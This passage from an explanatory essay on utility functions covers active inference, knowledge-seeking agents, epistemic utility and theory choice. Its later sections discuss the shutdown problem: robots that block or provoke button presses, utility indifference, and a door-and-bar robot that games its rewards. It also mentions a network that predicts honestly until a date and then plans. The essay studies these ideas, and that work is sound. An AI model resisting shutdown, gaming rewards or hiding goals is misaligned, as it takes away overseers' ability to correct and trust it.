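Proponents have since offered other foundations. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the form of expected free energy to a version of the theory that considers whole paths through time, and presents it as combining Bayesian decision theory with the theory of experimental design. This avoids the argument that Millidge and colleagues criticised, but the conflict with independence remains because it depends only on the formula.

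A newer derivation starts from variational free energy and changes the model instead of the objective. Bert de Vries and colleagues published it in 2025, and *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) explains how it works. The modeller adds extra factors, called epistemic priors, which make informative states and actions more probable in the model. With suitable priors, as *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) sets out, the variational free energy of the enlarged model becomes

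$$F=\text{expected value of }G+\text{complexity}+\text{constant},$$

where complexity measures how far the system's beliefs and plans depart from its original model. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the result to systems that are also learning how their actions and observations work.

This answers part of the objection, because a single free energy can now cover both perception and planning. But the modeller chooses the epistemic priors to make expected free energy appear, and a system without them could minimise free energy equally well. The result therefore shows that minimising free energy is compatible with seeking information, not that it requires it. Because complexity is never negative, a system minimising total free energy may also choose a policy closer to its original model over the one with the lowest $G$.

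The epistemic priors also depend on the beliefs that the system is adjusting. Gottwald and Braun raised this problem in 2020 about the most popular earlier version of active inference. Ordinary variational inference fits beliefs to a fixed target, but in that version the target contains expected free energy, which changes as the beliefs change. Researchers usually dealt with this by optimising beliefs and actions separately, and Gottwald and Braun showed that perception and action then minimise two different free energies. The newer derivation has one objective and explicitly requires a self-consistent solution. The system still has to find beliefs that fit a target made partly from those beliefs, just as the petrol forecaster had to find a forecast that matched the chance it produced.

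## When the goals are scientific

The forecaster with the coin-tossing machine gained information every day by seeing how the coins landed, but a scientist wouldn't call that research. Scientists want to know how the world works, and neither a low error rate nor a steady supply of information guarantees that knowledge. A system with scientific goals therefore needs a different utility function, and a system with several such goals may not have a utility function.

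### Correct predictions or knowledge

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared ideal planners with unlimited computing power and different goals. Each planner starts with a prior probability for every program that could be producing its observations, and discards the programs that its observations contradict. Let $h$ be the planner's history so far and $\rho(h)$ the total prior probability of the programs that remain. A prediction-seeking agent has the utility function

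$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it predicted its latest observation correctly}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and adds this up over a fixed number of future steps. A knowledge-seeking agent has $u(h)=-\rho(h)$ and counts only the value at the end of the period. It does best by ruling out as many programs as possible.

Ring and Orseau then gave the agents a "delusion box", a device that can replace their observations with anything they program it to show. Suppose eight programs are equally likely, and each morning's observation rules out half of those that remain. An agent that observes the world for 100 mornings will, on average, get 1.5 of the first three predictions wrong and the rest right, for a total of 98.5 correct. If it sets the box to show a blank screen, it gets all 100 right, so the prediction-seeking agent chooses the blank screen. The knowledge-seeking agent chooses to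 observe the world because it gets −1/8 for doing so and −1 for the blank screen.

This is the dark-room problem again, but the reply that worked for active inference doesn't work here. The prediction-seeking agent's error depends on what it actually forecasts, so no separate goal distribution gives it a reason to leave. Ring and Orseau argue informally for most of these results, and for the knowledge seeker they claim only that an optimal agent would not use the box consistently.

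They also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. There, the prediction-seeking agent has to stay intact to keep watching its blank screen, so it behaves much like an agent whose only goal is survival. But to notice threats it has to observe its surroundings, which leads to prediction errors.

Both agents maximise expected utility by construction, and an observer can write down their utility functions in advance. The knowledge seeker's function depends on its prior, however, so two knowledge seekers with different priors can assign different utilities to the same history.

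### The noisy screen

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the knowledge seeker, an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Its utility function works well in a world without randomness, where an observation can surprise the agent only if the agent was ignorant of something. In a random world, an observation can surprise the agent without teaching it anything.

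Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate the two sources of surprise. The agent's forecast of an observation $e$ is

$$\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e),$$

where $w_\nu$ is its confidence in hypothesis $\nu$ and $\nu(e)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gives to $e$. A forecast of 50% can come from uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, from randomness within a hypothesis, or from both. Three coins illustrate this:

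| What the agent believes about the coin | Forecast of heads | Expected surprise at one toss | Expected information about the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| It favours one side, 80% to 20%, but the agent doesn't know which | 50% | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| It has two heads or two tails | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

An agent with utility $-\ln\xi$ seeks surprise and is indifferent between the three coins on the first toss. After that, the coin with two identical sides gives no more surprise, while the fair coin gives another 0.693 nats on every toss. The agent will therefore toss the fair coin for ever, or watch static on a television.

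*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaces surprise with information gain, meaning the fall in the agent's uncertainty about the hypotheses. Static doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so it has no value to the agent. The agent also avoids traps it could never escape.

Most importantly for science, this agent learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that a Bayesian agent that only pursues rewards learns to predict what follows from its own way of behaving. It generally doesn't learn what would have happened if it had behaved differently. For example, a forecaster who never touches a cloud-seeding lever can predict the weather perfectly without knowing what the lever does, whereas the information seeker would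 want to find out.

Small changes to such a formula can reverse an agent's choices. Leike and Hutter give an example in which the world may end before the agent's next observation. One action leads to an observation 10% of the time, and that observation shows which of two hypotheses is true. Another action leads to an observation 50% of the time, but the observation is the same under both hypotheses. If a surprise seeker's formula leaves out the chance of seeing nothing, the informative action scores 0.432 bits and the useless one 0.5. If the designer rescales the probabilities to add up to one, the scores become 1 and 0.

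### Preferring pleasant surprises

The psychologist Gershman (2025) proposes in *Subjective functions* that people and animals choose their goals to maximise expected prediction error. This error is how well things go minus how well the agent expected them to go, so it is positive only when they go better than expected. It is a different quantity from the error that a forecaster minimises.

Let $r_t$ be the reward at time $t$, $\hat V(s_t)$ the agent's estimate of the total reward still to come from situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The error is

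$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

When the agent adds up its discounted errors, each estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. What remains is

$$U=V-\hat V,$$

the true value of a course of action minus the agent's estimate at the start.

Suppose someone can choose between three puzzles, and each is worth the difference between her actual success rate and the rate she expects. She correctly expects to solve the easy one 90% of the time, so it is worth 0. She correctly expects never to solve the impossible one, so it is also worth 0. She thinks she will solve the third 20% of the time but could manage 60%, so it is worth 0.4 and she picks it. Once practice has taught her what she can do, her estimate rises to 60% and the puzzle's value falls to 0. Gershman cites experiments in which people prefer tasks on which they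 are improving, and others in which people get used to good fortune and stop enjoying it.

While the estimate stays fixed, subtracting it doesn't change the best way to tackle a given puzzle, so she solves it as any reward maximiser would. But her ranking of the puzzles changes as she learns. A single utility function can represent her choices over time only if each outcome includes what she expected beforehand, as with the coin-tossing forecaster, whose outcomes had to include her beliefs.

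A preference for pleasant surprises is a poor substitute for curiosity, because an agent whose estimates are too optimistic can expect the truth to disappoint it and does better to put off learning it. Gershman connects this to people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests. When estimates are too pessimistic, the same formula predicts that the agent will seek information. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave them food half the time to one that always did, but only when coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming. A scientist with this utility function would test the theories she had undervalued and avoid testing her favourites.

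### Truth and informativeness

Philosophers call the value of holding accurate beliefs "epistemic utility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that they use it to argue for rules about what to believe and how to gather evidence, as decision theorists use ordinary utility to argue for rules about action. Many measure it with strictly proper scoring rules.

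In the 1960s, the philosopher Isaac Levi observed that anyone who only wants to avoid error can say something trivially true, so an inquirer must also want an informative answer. Suppose a geologist gives a fossil a 55% chance of being Jurassic, 30% Cretaceous, 10% Triassic and 5% Permian. She can answer with one period or a set of them. In Levi's scheme, an answer that leaves $k$ of the four periods open has utility $1-qk/4$ if it is true and $-qk/4$ if it is false, where $q$, between 0 and 1, is her boldness. The expected utility is therefore the answer's probability minus $qk/4$.

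| Answer | Probability | Expected utility, $q=1$ | Expected utility, $q=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic | 55% | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| Jurassic or Cretaceous | 85% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Any but Permian | 95% | 0.20 | 0.725 |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | 0.70 |

The bold geologist narrows it down to two periods, while the cautious one rules out only the Permian. Because $q$ is never above 1, no false answer is worth more than a true one. Each geologist has a consistent utility function over pairs of an answer and a fact, but they can't determine from the evidence which value of $q$ to use.

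### The children in the summerhouse

Information has value in Levi's scheme, but the geologist's answer doesn't affect the fossil. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* retells a case that the philosopher Hilary Greaves described in 2013, in which a belief does affect the facts. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, they will all come out to play. As her confidence that there is one rises, each child's chance of coming out falls steadily, reaching 1/2 when she is certain.

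Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse. If Emily believes what she sees, her error about the child in front of her is 0. The best she can do for each of the others is to say 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25, so her total is 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, she has an error of 1 on that question, but she can be certain, and right, about the other ten. Her total is 1. With confidence $x$ that the child is there, her expected total is

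$$(1-x)^2+10\cdot\frac{x}{2}\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)=1+3x-1.5x^2,$$

which rises all the way from 1 to 2.5. Believing her own eyes is the worst thing she can do.

Believing the falsehood adds 1 to Emily's error and each child in the summerhouse removes 0.25, so accepting the bribe lowers her total error if there are more than four of them. Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, just as it didn't keep the petrol forecaster honest. Switching to logarithmic error doesn't help much either. Certainty in the falsehood would then give her infinite error, but she would still do best with about 6% confidence that the child she can see is there.

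Some philosophers accept that if accuracy is all that matters about beliefs, it is worth making one mistake to get ten answers. This conclusion seems wrong to us because our beliefs hardly ever control the facts, so following the evidence almost never conflicts with being accurate.

Other defenders of accuracy deny that the bribe makes Emily more accurate. She also has beliefs about compound claims, such as "there is a child here and the first of the others is playing", and her one false belief makes her wrong about many of them. Averaged over every claim that can be built from the eleven simple ones, her squared error is 0.2498 when she is honest and 0.5 when she takes the full bribe. Adding more children never makes the full bribe worthwhile, but a smaller bribe still is. If she is 40% confident that there is a child in front of her, each of the others has an 80% chance of playing, and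 her average error falls to 0.2485.

People who reject the trade altogether usually say that beliefs should fit the facts, and that Emily shouldn't get credit for facts she has brought about. They compare beliefs while holding the children's behaviour fixed. Only honesty is stable by this test, because if Emily has denied that there is a child in front of her, she could always reduce her error by admitting it. For the same reason, 40% was the only fixed point for the petrol forecaster.

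No utility function equal to minus her total error would lead Emily to reject the bribe. She could instead use minus the squared gap between her confidence in each claim and its chance of being true, which gives 0 for honesty and −1 for taking the full bribe. But she would also score 0 whether she guessed 50% for each of ten fair coins or knew how all ten had landed, so a scientist with this utility function would have no reason to run an experiment.

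She could instead keep total error as her measure and add a penalty for denying what she sees. With a penalty of 9, she refuses the full bribe if there are 40 children or fewer and accepts it if there are more. Only an infinite penalty would make her refuse no matter how many children there were, and it would break the continuity axiom, as an infinite logarithmic error does.

Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, see a more fundamental problem. They argue that philosophers have used the name "epistemic decision theory" for two different projects, and that the theory, as Blackwell and Drucker understand it, can't include the almost universal demand for proper measures of accuracy.

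### Three theories and three aims

Scientists value more than accuracy in a theory. In *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (2026), Thais, Trotta and colleagues argue that science aims at understanding, and that an oracle which always predicted correctly would not be doing science. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the folded shapes of proteins without explaining why they fold that way. They propose norms such as coherence, calibration and intelligibility, drawing partly on a 1977 essay by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as qualities of a good theory. He thought that scientists who shared this list could still disagree about theories, because it includes no rule for weighing one item against another.

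Suppose meteorologists have three theories of how storms form, and rank them from best to worst on three of Kuhn's criteria:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Theory A beats theory B on accuracy and scope, B beats theory C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. A committee that went by the majority of criteria would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the same kind of cycle as the newspaper's preferences among its three forecasters. No utility function over the theories could represent these preferences.

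Majority rule isn't specially to blame. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings faces a problem of this kind, and in 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha applied the theorem to theories, with criteria in place of voters. Suppose there are at least three theories and a finite number of criteria, and we want a rule that turns the rankings by each criterion into one overall ranking, complete and transitive. Arrow's conditions then become:

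- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives an answer for every possible set of rankings.
- **Pareto.** If one theory is better than another by every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- **Independence.** The overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- **No dictator.** No single criterion decides every comparison regardless of the others.

No rule for choosing between theories satisfies all four of Arrow's conditions. If those conditions are right for science, there is no acceptable way to choose between theories, whereas Kuhn had said there were many.

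The storm theories can show how the proof works. Suppose the overall ranking always follows accuracy and simplicity when they agree. They both put B above C, so B must rank above C overall. If B also ranks above A, the overall ranking follows simplicity against both other criteria. If it doesn't, A ranks at least as high as B and therefore above C, so the overall ranking follows accuracy against both others. Either way, one criterion alone has decided the order of a pair. Independence means that it must decide that pair's order wherever the third theory ranks, and a longer argument extends this to every other pair. By Pareto, the overall ranking always follows the full group of criteria when they agree, and repeating the argument shrinks this group until only one criterion, the dictator, is left.

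Awarding points for each place avoids both cycles and dictators, but it breaks independence. With two points for first place and one for second, the three theories tie on three points each. If someone then shows that A is simpler than C after all, though still less simple than B, A beats B by four points to three, although nobody has learned anything new about how A and B compare.

### Measuring the aims on one scale

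The philosopher Michael Morreau replied to Okasha that the rule doesn't have to handle every set of rankings. A theory's simplicity is fixed, he argued, so the rule never has to deal with imaginary cases in which a simple theory is complicated. This restriction may leave too few cases for Arrow's proof to work, but it doesn't supply a rule, and the rankings of the actual theories may still form a cycle.

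Scientists could also accept a dictator by always choosing the most accurate theory and using simplicity and scope only to break ties. This gives a complete ranking, but a tiny gain in accuracy would outweigh any loss of simplicity.

Okasha favoured a way around the impossibility that the economist Amartya Sen had found for voting. Arrow's rule uses only rankings, which don't show whether A is far more accurate than B or only slightly. If we can measure how much more accurate A is and compare that with how much simpler B is, the impossibility no longer holds.

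Statisticians already do this when they choose between models. They measure accuracy by the log likelihood, which is the negative of the model's total logarithmic error on the data, and complexity by the number of fitted parameters. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, published in the 1970s, amounts to subtracting the number of parameters from the log likelihood. Gideon Schwarz's, published in 1978, subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. With 100 observations, that is about 2.3 per parameter.

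| Parameters | Log likelihood | Akaike's score | Schwarz's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −120 | −123 | −126.9 |
| 5 | −117 | −122 | −128.5 |
| 9 | −115 | −124 | −135.7 |

Each score ranks the models without cycles, and the comparison between two of them doesn't depend on the third. But Akaike's score ranks the model with five parameters first, while Schwarz's ranks the one with three first. Akaike derived his penalty for extra parameters from the aim of predicting new data, since extra parameters fit chance patterns in the old data that won't recur. Schwarz's score approximates a comparison of how probable each model is given the data. In both cases, simplicity can be put on the same scale as accuracy because it serves a further aim. Nobody has a comparable derivation for scope, or for the understanding that Thais and colleagues say AlphaFold doesn't provide.

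A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows how aims can be combined consistently. Suppose each aim has its own utility function over lotteries, and the scientist's overall preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose also that she is indifferent between two lotteries whenever they have the same expected utility for every aim. Then her overall utility must be a weighted sum of the separate utilities, plus a constant. So to have a consistent utility function, she must be willing to give up accuracy for scope at a fixed rate, whichever theories she is comparing.

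A system with a single scientific aim, such as gaining information about a stated set of hypotheses, has a consistent utility function as long as the description of each outcome includes what the system believed. A system with several aims has one if somebody has fixed how much progress on one aim is worth a given amount of progress on another. Many scientists have only partial views about these trade-offs, so their rankings of theories are incomplete, like the weather office's ranking of its rain and snow models, and no single utility function represents them.

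## When the goals depend on the scenario

A system can have different aims at different times, unlike a scientist who has several at once. Suppose a predictor has learned from records of chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. It predicts moves that protect the queen when a record is headed "chess", and moves that give the queen away when the heading is "antichess".

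Judged only by positions on the board, this system contradicts itself, because it seems to rank keeping the queen both above and below losing her. But if each outcome is a pair made up of the heading and the position, one utility function covers every case:

| Heading | Keeps the queen | Loses the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 |
| Antichess | 0 | 1 |

This function is more informative than the trivial one that fits any behaviour, because two short rules cover games nobody has played yet. But it describes the players better than the predictor. If the records come from beginners who blunder their queen in 20% of such positions, an accurate predictor gives the blunder a 20% chance, but a system that maximised the function in the table would never choose it. In *One path to coherence*, porby therefore defines an ideal predictor's utility function over its own outputs, given its inputs.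 The function $-(x-p)^2$ has this form, where $p$ is now how often players under that heading make the move.

### Predicting agents with nothing in common

porby argues that training on many different agents removes any preference that doesn't depend on the input. Suppose players keep their queen in 95% of certain chess positions, but a taste for antichess leaks into the predictor's forecast and lowers it to 85%. Its expected logarithmic error rises by 0.051, so training weakens the leak. If the records also include Go players, players of every strength, computer programs and readings from physical experiments, it becomes very hard to find a preference they all share.

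A preference can be present in every scenario without always deciding the choice. porby gives the example of someone who assigns −1 to bread, 100 to cheese and 1,000 to garlic. He chooses garlic bread (999) over cheese (100), even though he dislikes bread in every scenario.

The argument is weaker for a predictor trained only on what people write, because people have some preferences in common. porby accepts that such a predictor might keep values shared by all humans. The argument also covers only preferences copied from the agents in the records, so it doesn't rule out a network that developed a goal of its own, such as the one that forecasts honestly until January 2026 and then starts to plan.

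### The predictor and its characters

Writers on language models often call the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A villain in a story may want his plan to succeed, but the model can write both the plan and the mistake that ruins it. The model's utility function differs from the villain's because it ranks forecasts of the text rather than events in the story.

The laws of physics govern everything in a student's brain, but if the student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student's ignorance, not to physics. Likewise, if a language model writes a speech by a robot pleading for its life, the speech is evidence about the robot in the story, and much weaker evidence that the model wants to keep running.

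A character's plan can still have real effects, for example if someone connects the model's text to an email account. Developers also train most language models further so that a helpful assistant character appears without anyone describing it. porby suspects that this training builds some of the assistant's values into the network, so they no longer depend on an explicit input. The assistant may therefore have preferences that the original predictor lacked.

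### State-dependent utility

Economists had already worked out how to represent goals that vary with circumstances. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) assign a utility to each combination of a prize and a state of the world. They had in mind cases such as life, health and heirloom insurance, where money may be worth more or less to someone after a loss.

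In one of their examples, a football fan chooses between the stadium and the television, and goes to the stadium only if the chance of rain is below 10%. These utilities fit that choice:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Stadium | 1 | −9 |
| Television | 0 | 0 |

At a 10% chance of rain, the stadium's expected utility is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as the television's. Adding 20 to both numbers in the rain column never changes his choice between the stadium and the television, just as a bonus for rain didn't change the weather forecaster's announcements. But with the extra 20, he would pay to make it rain.

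In general, if $w(x,s)$ represents someone's choices among acts, where $x$ is the prize and $s$ the state, then so does

$$c\,w(x,s)+d(s),$$

for any positive $c$ and any choice of a separate constant $d(s)$ for each state. The function $w$ also mixes beliefs with desires, because it equals the probability of the state times the utility of the prize in that state. As Karni and Schmeidler report, Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1974 that observation could not separate the two. Dina and Eli, who had different beliefs and utilities but always made the same forecasts, illustrate his point.

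Karni and Schmeidler solve this by asking about more choices. The fan also ranks lotteries over pairs of a prize and a state, such as "television while the sun shines" against "stadium in the rain", including lotteries that give rain different probabilities. If these preferences and his ordinary ones both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agree within each state, a single utility function over pairs represents both, and it is unique up to scale and zero point. His probabilities are also unique, as long as in every state he prefers some prizes to others.

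Whether the probabilities are unique depends on the details of the questions. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, used preferences under one hypothetical probability distribution. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the choice of that distribution is arbitrary, so this version doesn't guarantee unique probabilities, whereas an approach based on the 1980 version does.

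People reveal preferences between outcomes in different states when they can influence which state occurs, although Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to imagine a real choice between watching television in sunshine and being at the stadium in the rain. Someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes the probabilities of how long he will live, so he is choosing between lotteries that give the same states different probabilities.

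### Choosing between scenarios

Suppose a game-playing system gets a utility of 1 if it achieves the object of the game it is playing and 0 if it fails. It succeeds in 60% of its chess games and 80% of its antichess games. If it could choose the game, it would choose antichess, for an expected utility of 0.8 instead of 0.6. If its chess utilities were multiplied by ten, it would make the same moves in both games, but it would choose chess, which would have an expected utility of 6.

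Watching the system play can't show which of these utility functions it has. An observer would need to see it choose a game, or at least make a choice before it knew which game it would play.

The predictor with utility $-(x-p)^2$ is less sensitive to this change. Its best possible score is 0 under every heading, and multiplying by ten leaves that score at 0, so a predictor that always finds the best forecast is indifferent between headings on either scale. A predictor that makes mistakes may prefer one heading, and rescaling can reverse that preference. If its average squared gap is 0.01 in chess and 0.02 in antichess, it does better with chess records. Multiplying the chess scores by ten raises the chess loss to 0.1, so it then does better with antichess records.

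Designers who write a separate goal for each scenario have therefore set an exchange rate between the scenarios, whether they meant to or not. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that starts at the door of a concert, where it gives wristbands to people it thinks are old enough to drink. It loses 1 point if a human check finds a mistake, and 1 point if it asks for identification. Later it works at the bar, where it gets 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

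Each goal works well alone. A robot with only the door goal gives wristbands to people who look old enough, and one with only the bar goal serves people with wristbands. A robot with both goals gives everyone a wristband, because that lets it serve more drinks. Half the visitors are under age, the robot judges age correctly two times in three, and humans check only 1% of its decisions. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young has an expected value of about 0.99 points, compared with 0 for refusing one.

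Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest making the bar reward depend on something the robot can't influence. The robot gets the point if the customer *would* have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's identification. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

### The shutdown button

A shutdown button creates the same problem with higher stakes. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers a robot with one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down. The second applies if somebody presses the button, and the first applies otherwise.

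Suppose normal work is worth 10, and the chance that somebody presses the button is 50%. The robot can spend 1 unit of work on blocking the button, which lowers that chance to 10%, or on provoking people to press it, which raises the chance to 90%. After a press, shutting down is worth $c$ and carrying on is worth $c-1$. The robot's expected utilities are:

| Value of shutting down, $c$ | Leaves the button alone | Blocks it | Provokes a press |
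|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The robot obeys the button in every row, since $c$ is always more than $c-1$. But it blocks the button when $c$ is 0 and provokes people into pressing it when $c$ is 20. Soares and colleagues warn that a robot unable to press the button itself might deliberately cause harm so that people would press it.

A designer could set $c$ to 10, but only if they knew what normal work would be worth. If the robot then won a lottery, its work might be worth 50, and it would start protecting itself.

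Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction that keeps the two scenarios level without anyone having to know their values. His example was an AI that people could blow up with explosives. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to some chance event. Let $\bar u_1$ be their average utility if the event happens and $\bar u_0$ their average if it doesn't. In the worlds where it happens, replace the utility $u$ with

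$$v=u-\bar u_1+\bar u_0.$$

Subtracting $\bar u_1$ makes the average utility in those worlds zero, and adding $\bar u_0$ makes it equal to the average in the other worlds. The system is then indifferent to how likely the event is. Within each group, every world's utility changes by the same amount, so the system ranks the worlds in that group as before.

Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 to the robot whether or not anyone presses it, and both forms of interference are worth 9. This holds for every value of $c$, so the robot leaves the button alone and still shuts down after a press. Its utility function now depends on what it expected just before the event, much as the coin-tossing forecaster's did.

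However, the correction also removes the robot's incentive to prevent damage after the button is pressed. Suppose the robot is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would take 0.01 units of work. Its expected utility is 9.99 if it does this work and 10 if it doesn't. The machines may cause terrible damage after a press, but the correction compensates the robot for any utility it loses in that scenario. Soares and colleagues prove that the robot won't give up any utility, however little, to keep its machines under control.

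The robot also has a reason to have the button pressed after bad news. Soares and colleagues imagine that it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. Suppose the robot builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the unpressed cases are worth 10, and the correction makes the pressed cases worth 10 as well. The robot therefore builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

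*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which indifference does keep a system obedient. The human has to stay vigilant and be able to shut down the system and anything it has built. The system has to treat every instruction as possible, and being cautious must not make it any worse at achieving its goals. The machinery example fails because it does not meet this last condition.

### Requests as evidence

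Some behaviour changes that look like goal changes come from new information. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat it, but also prefers not to eat it once its owner has objected.

Thorstad uses the example against a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about tampering once they had asked it to shut down, and that even an agent that didn't care would learn something from the request.

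Suppose a robot assigns carrying on a utility of 10 if it is harmless and −100 if it leads to disaster, and assigns shutting down a utility of 0. If the robot puts the chance of disaster at 1%, carrying on has an expected utility of 8.9. If a request to shut down raises its estimate to 20%, the expected utility falls to −12, so the robot chooses to shut down even though its utility function hasn't changed.

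This works only if the robot's goal is good enough for the request to count as a warning. Soares and colleagues describe a system that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction and isn't sure what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would use their complaints to learn more about what satisfies people, but wouldn't conclude that satisfaction was the wrong aim. Thorstad replies that this requires a further assumption about how little a system would care for human preferences, which Thornley's theorem doesn't supply.

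Another approach is to give agents no preferences between scenarios. As Thorstad describes, Cullen and colleagues trained agents in 2026 to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they would have no reason to prolong their operation. These preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function represents them. The agents collected coins on small grids, where reaching a button extended the game. They learned to choose each game length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

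Thorstad objects that an agent that picks each game length half the time can miss out on large gains. If the short game offers one coin and the long game offers a thousand, such an agent averages 500.5 coins, while an ordinary agent picks the long game and gets a thousand.

### Circumstances and wording

Any inconsistency disappears if enough detail counts as part of the scenario, so it matters which details should count. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people's choices changed when only the description of the outcomes changed. Participants imagined a deadly disease threatening 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 of them for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average outcome. When it was described as letting 400 die, only 22% chose it.

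If a system reverses its preference in this way and will pay 1 dollar to switch programmes, a trader can describe the programmes by lives saved and sell it the certain one, then describe them by deaths and sell it the gamble. After 50 rounds, the system will have paid 100 dollars and will hold the programme it started with.

Suppose someone wants an umbrella on wet days and sunglasses on dry ones, and also pays 1 dollar for each swap. If the weather alternates, she too pays every day and keeps returning to the same objects. But if having the right one is worth 5 dollars a day to her, she gains 4 dollars from each swap. Repeated trades drain a system when it gains nothing worth the fee, and when it doesn't foresee that the scenario will switch back.

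Counting the wording as part of each outcome makes the first system consistent, but the system has still lost money. porby makes the same point about agents with cyclic preferences, such as the professor with three contracts. These agents can satisfy the axioms by making their preferences conditional, but they will still lose resources, so competition would tend to eliminate them.

For a language model that only predicts text, the wording of a prompt is often relevant. A spelling mistake in a question is evidence about who wrote the page and how good the reply will be, so an accurate predictor should change its forecast of the next words. The same sensitivity is a fault in an assistant asked for the chance of rain. The models that gave less coherent probabilities after someone mentioned coffee were responding to a detail with no bearing on the stock market.

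### Goal-models

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *On Goal-Models* (2026) that utility functions may be the wrong way to describe goals that depend on the scenario. A goal-model is like a model of the world, except that it represents how the system wants the world to be. Ngo calls goal-models "local but deep", whereas he calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they score every possible world by a few simple features.

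An architect with a vision of a cathedral knows how its parts should fit together and can see which change would bring the building closer to the ideal. But she may not be able to say whether she would prefer a 60% chance of one flawed cathedral to a 40% chance of another. Similarly, a rocket locked on to a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss by a mile to the left.

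This fits a system whose goals depend on the scenario, since each scenario can have its own ideal and the system doesn't have to compare them. The difficulty returns when the system has to choose a scenario. Ngo notes that a school student who wants to run a large company can't just steer towards that goal, but first has to select among plans. He suggests that people select plans by steering towards an idea of who they are. That explains where the choices come from, but it doesn't ensure that they are consistent. Ngo calls the whole proposal inchoate.

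A commenter on the essay gave a working example, the decision transformer. It is a predictor trained on records of games, and its user asks it which move to expect given that the player wins. It plays reasonably well without a utility function, but it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win. Suppose players chose move A in 90% of past games and won 50% of those games. They chose move B in the other 10% and won 90% of those. Move A appears in 83% of the games they won because players chose it much more often. The predictor therefore usually plays A, while a system that maximised its chance of winning would play B, assuming the records reflect the moves' real effects.

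### Testing language models for one utility function

The main tests of whether a language model's choices fit one utility function have used assistants. If a model trained only to predict text is asked which of two things it prefers, it predicts how some writer would answer, and different opening text could suggest a different writer.

In an early test published in 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to divide between two options, in decisions about risk, delayed rewards, food and sharing money. They checked whether any utility function could explain the choices in each area. The model's choices were largely consistent, more so than those of human participants. They stayed consistent when the researchers varied the randomness of the model's answers or the age and sex of the person it was asked to imagine being, but became less consistent when the researchers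 described the same choices in different language.

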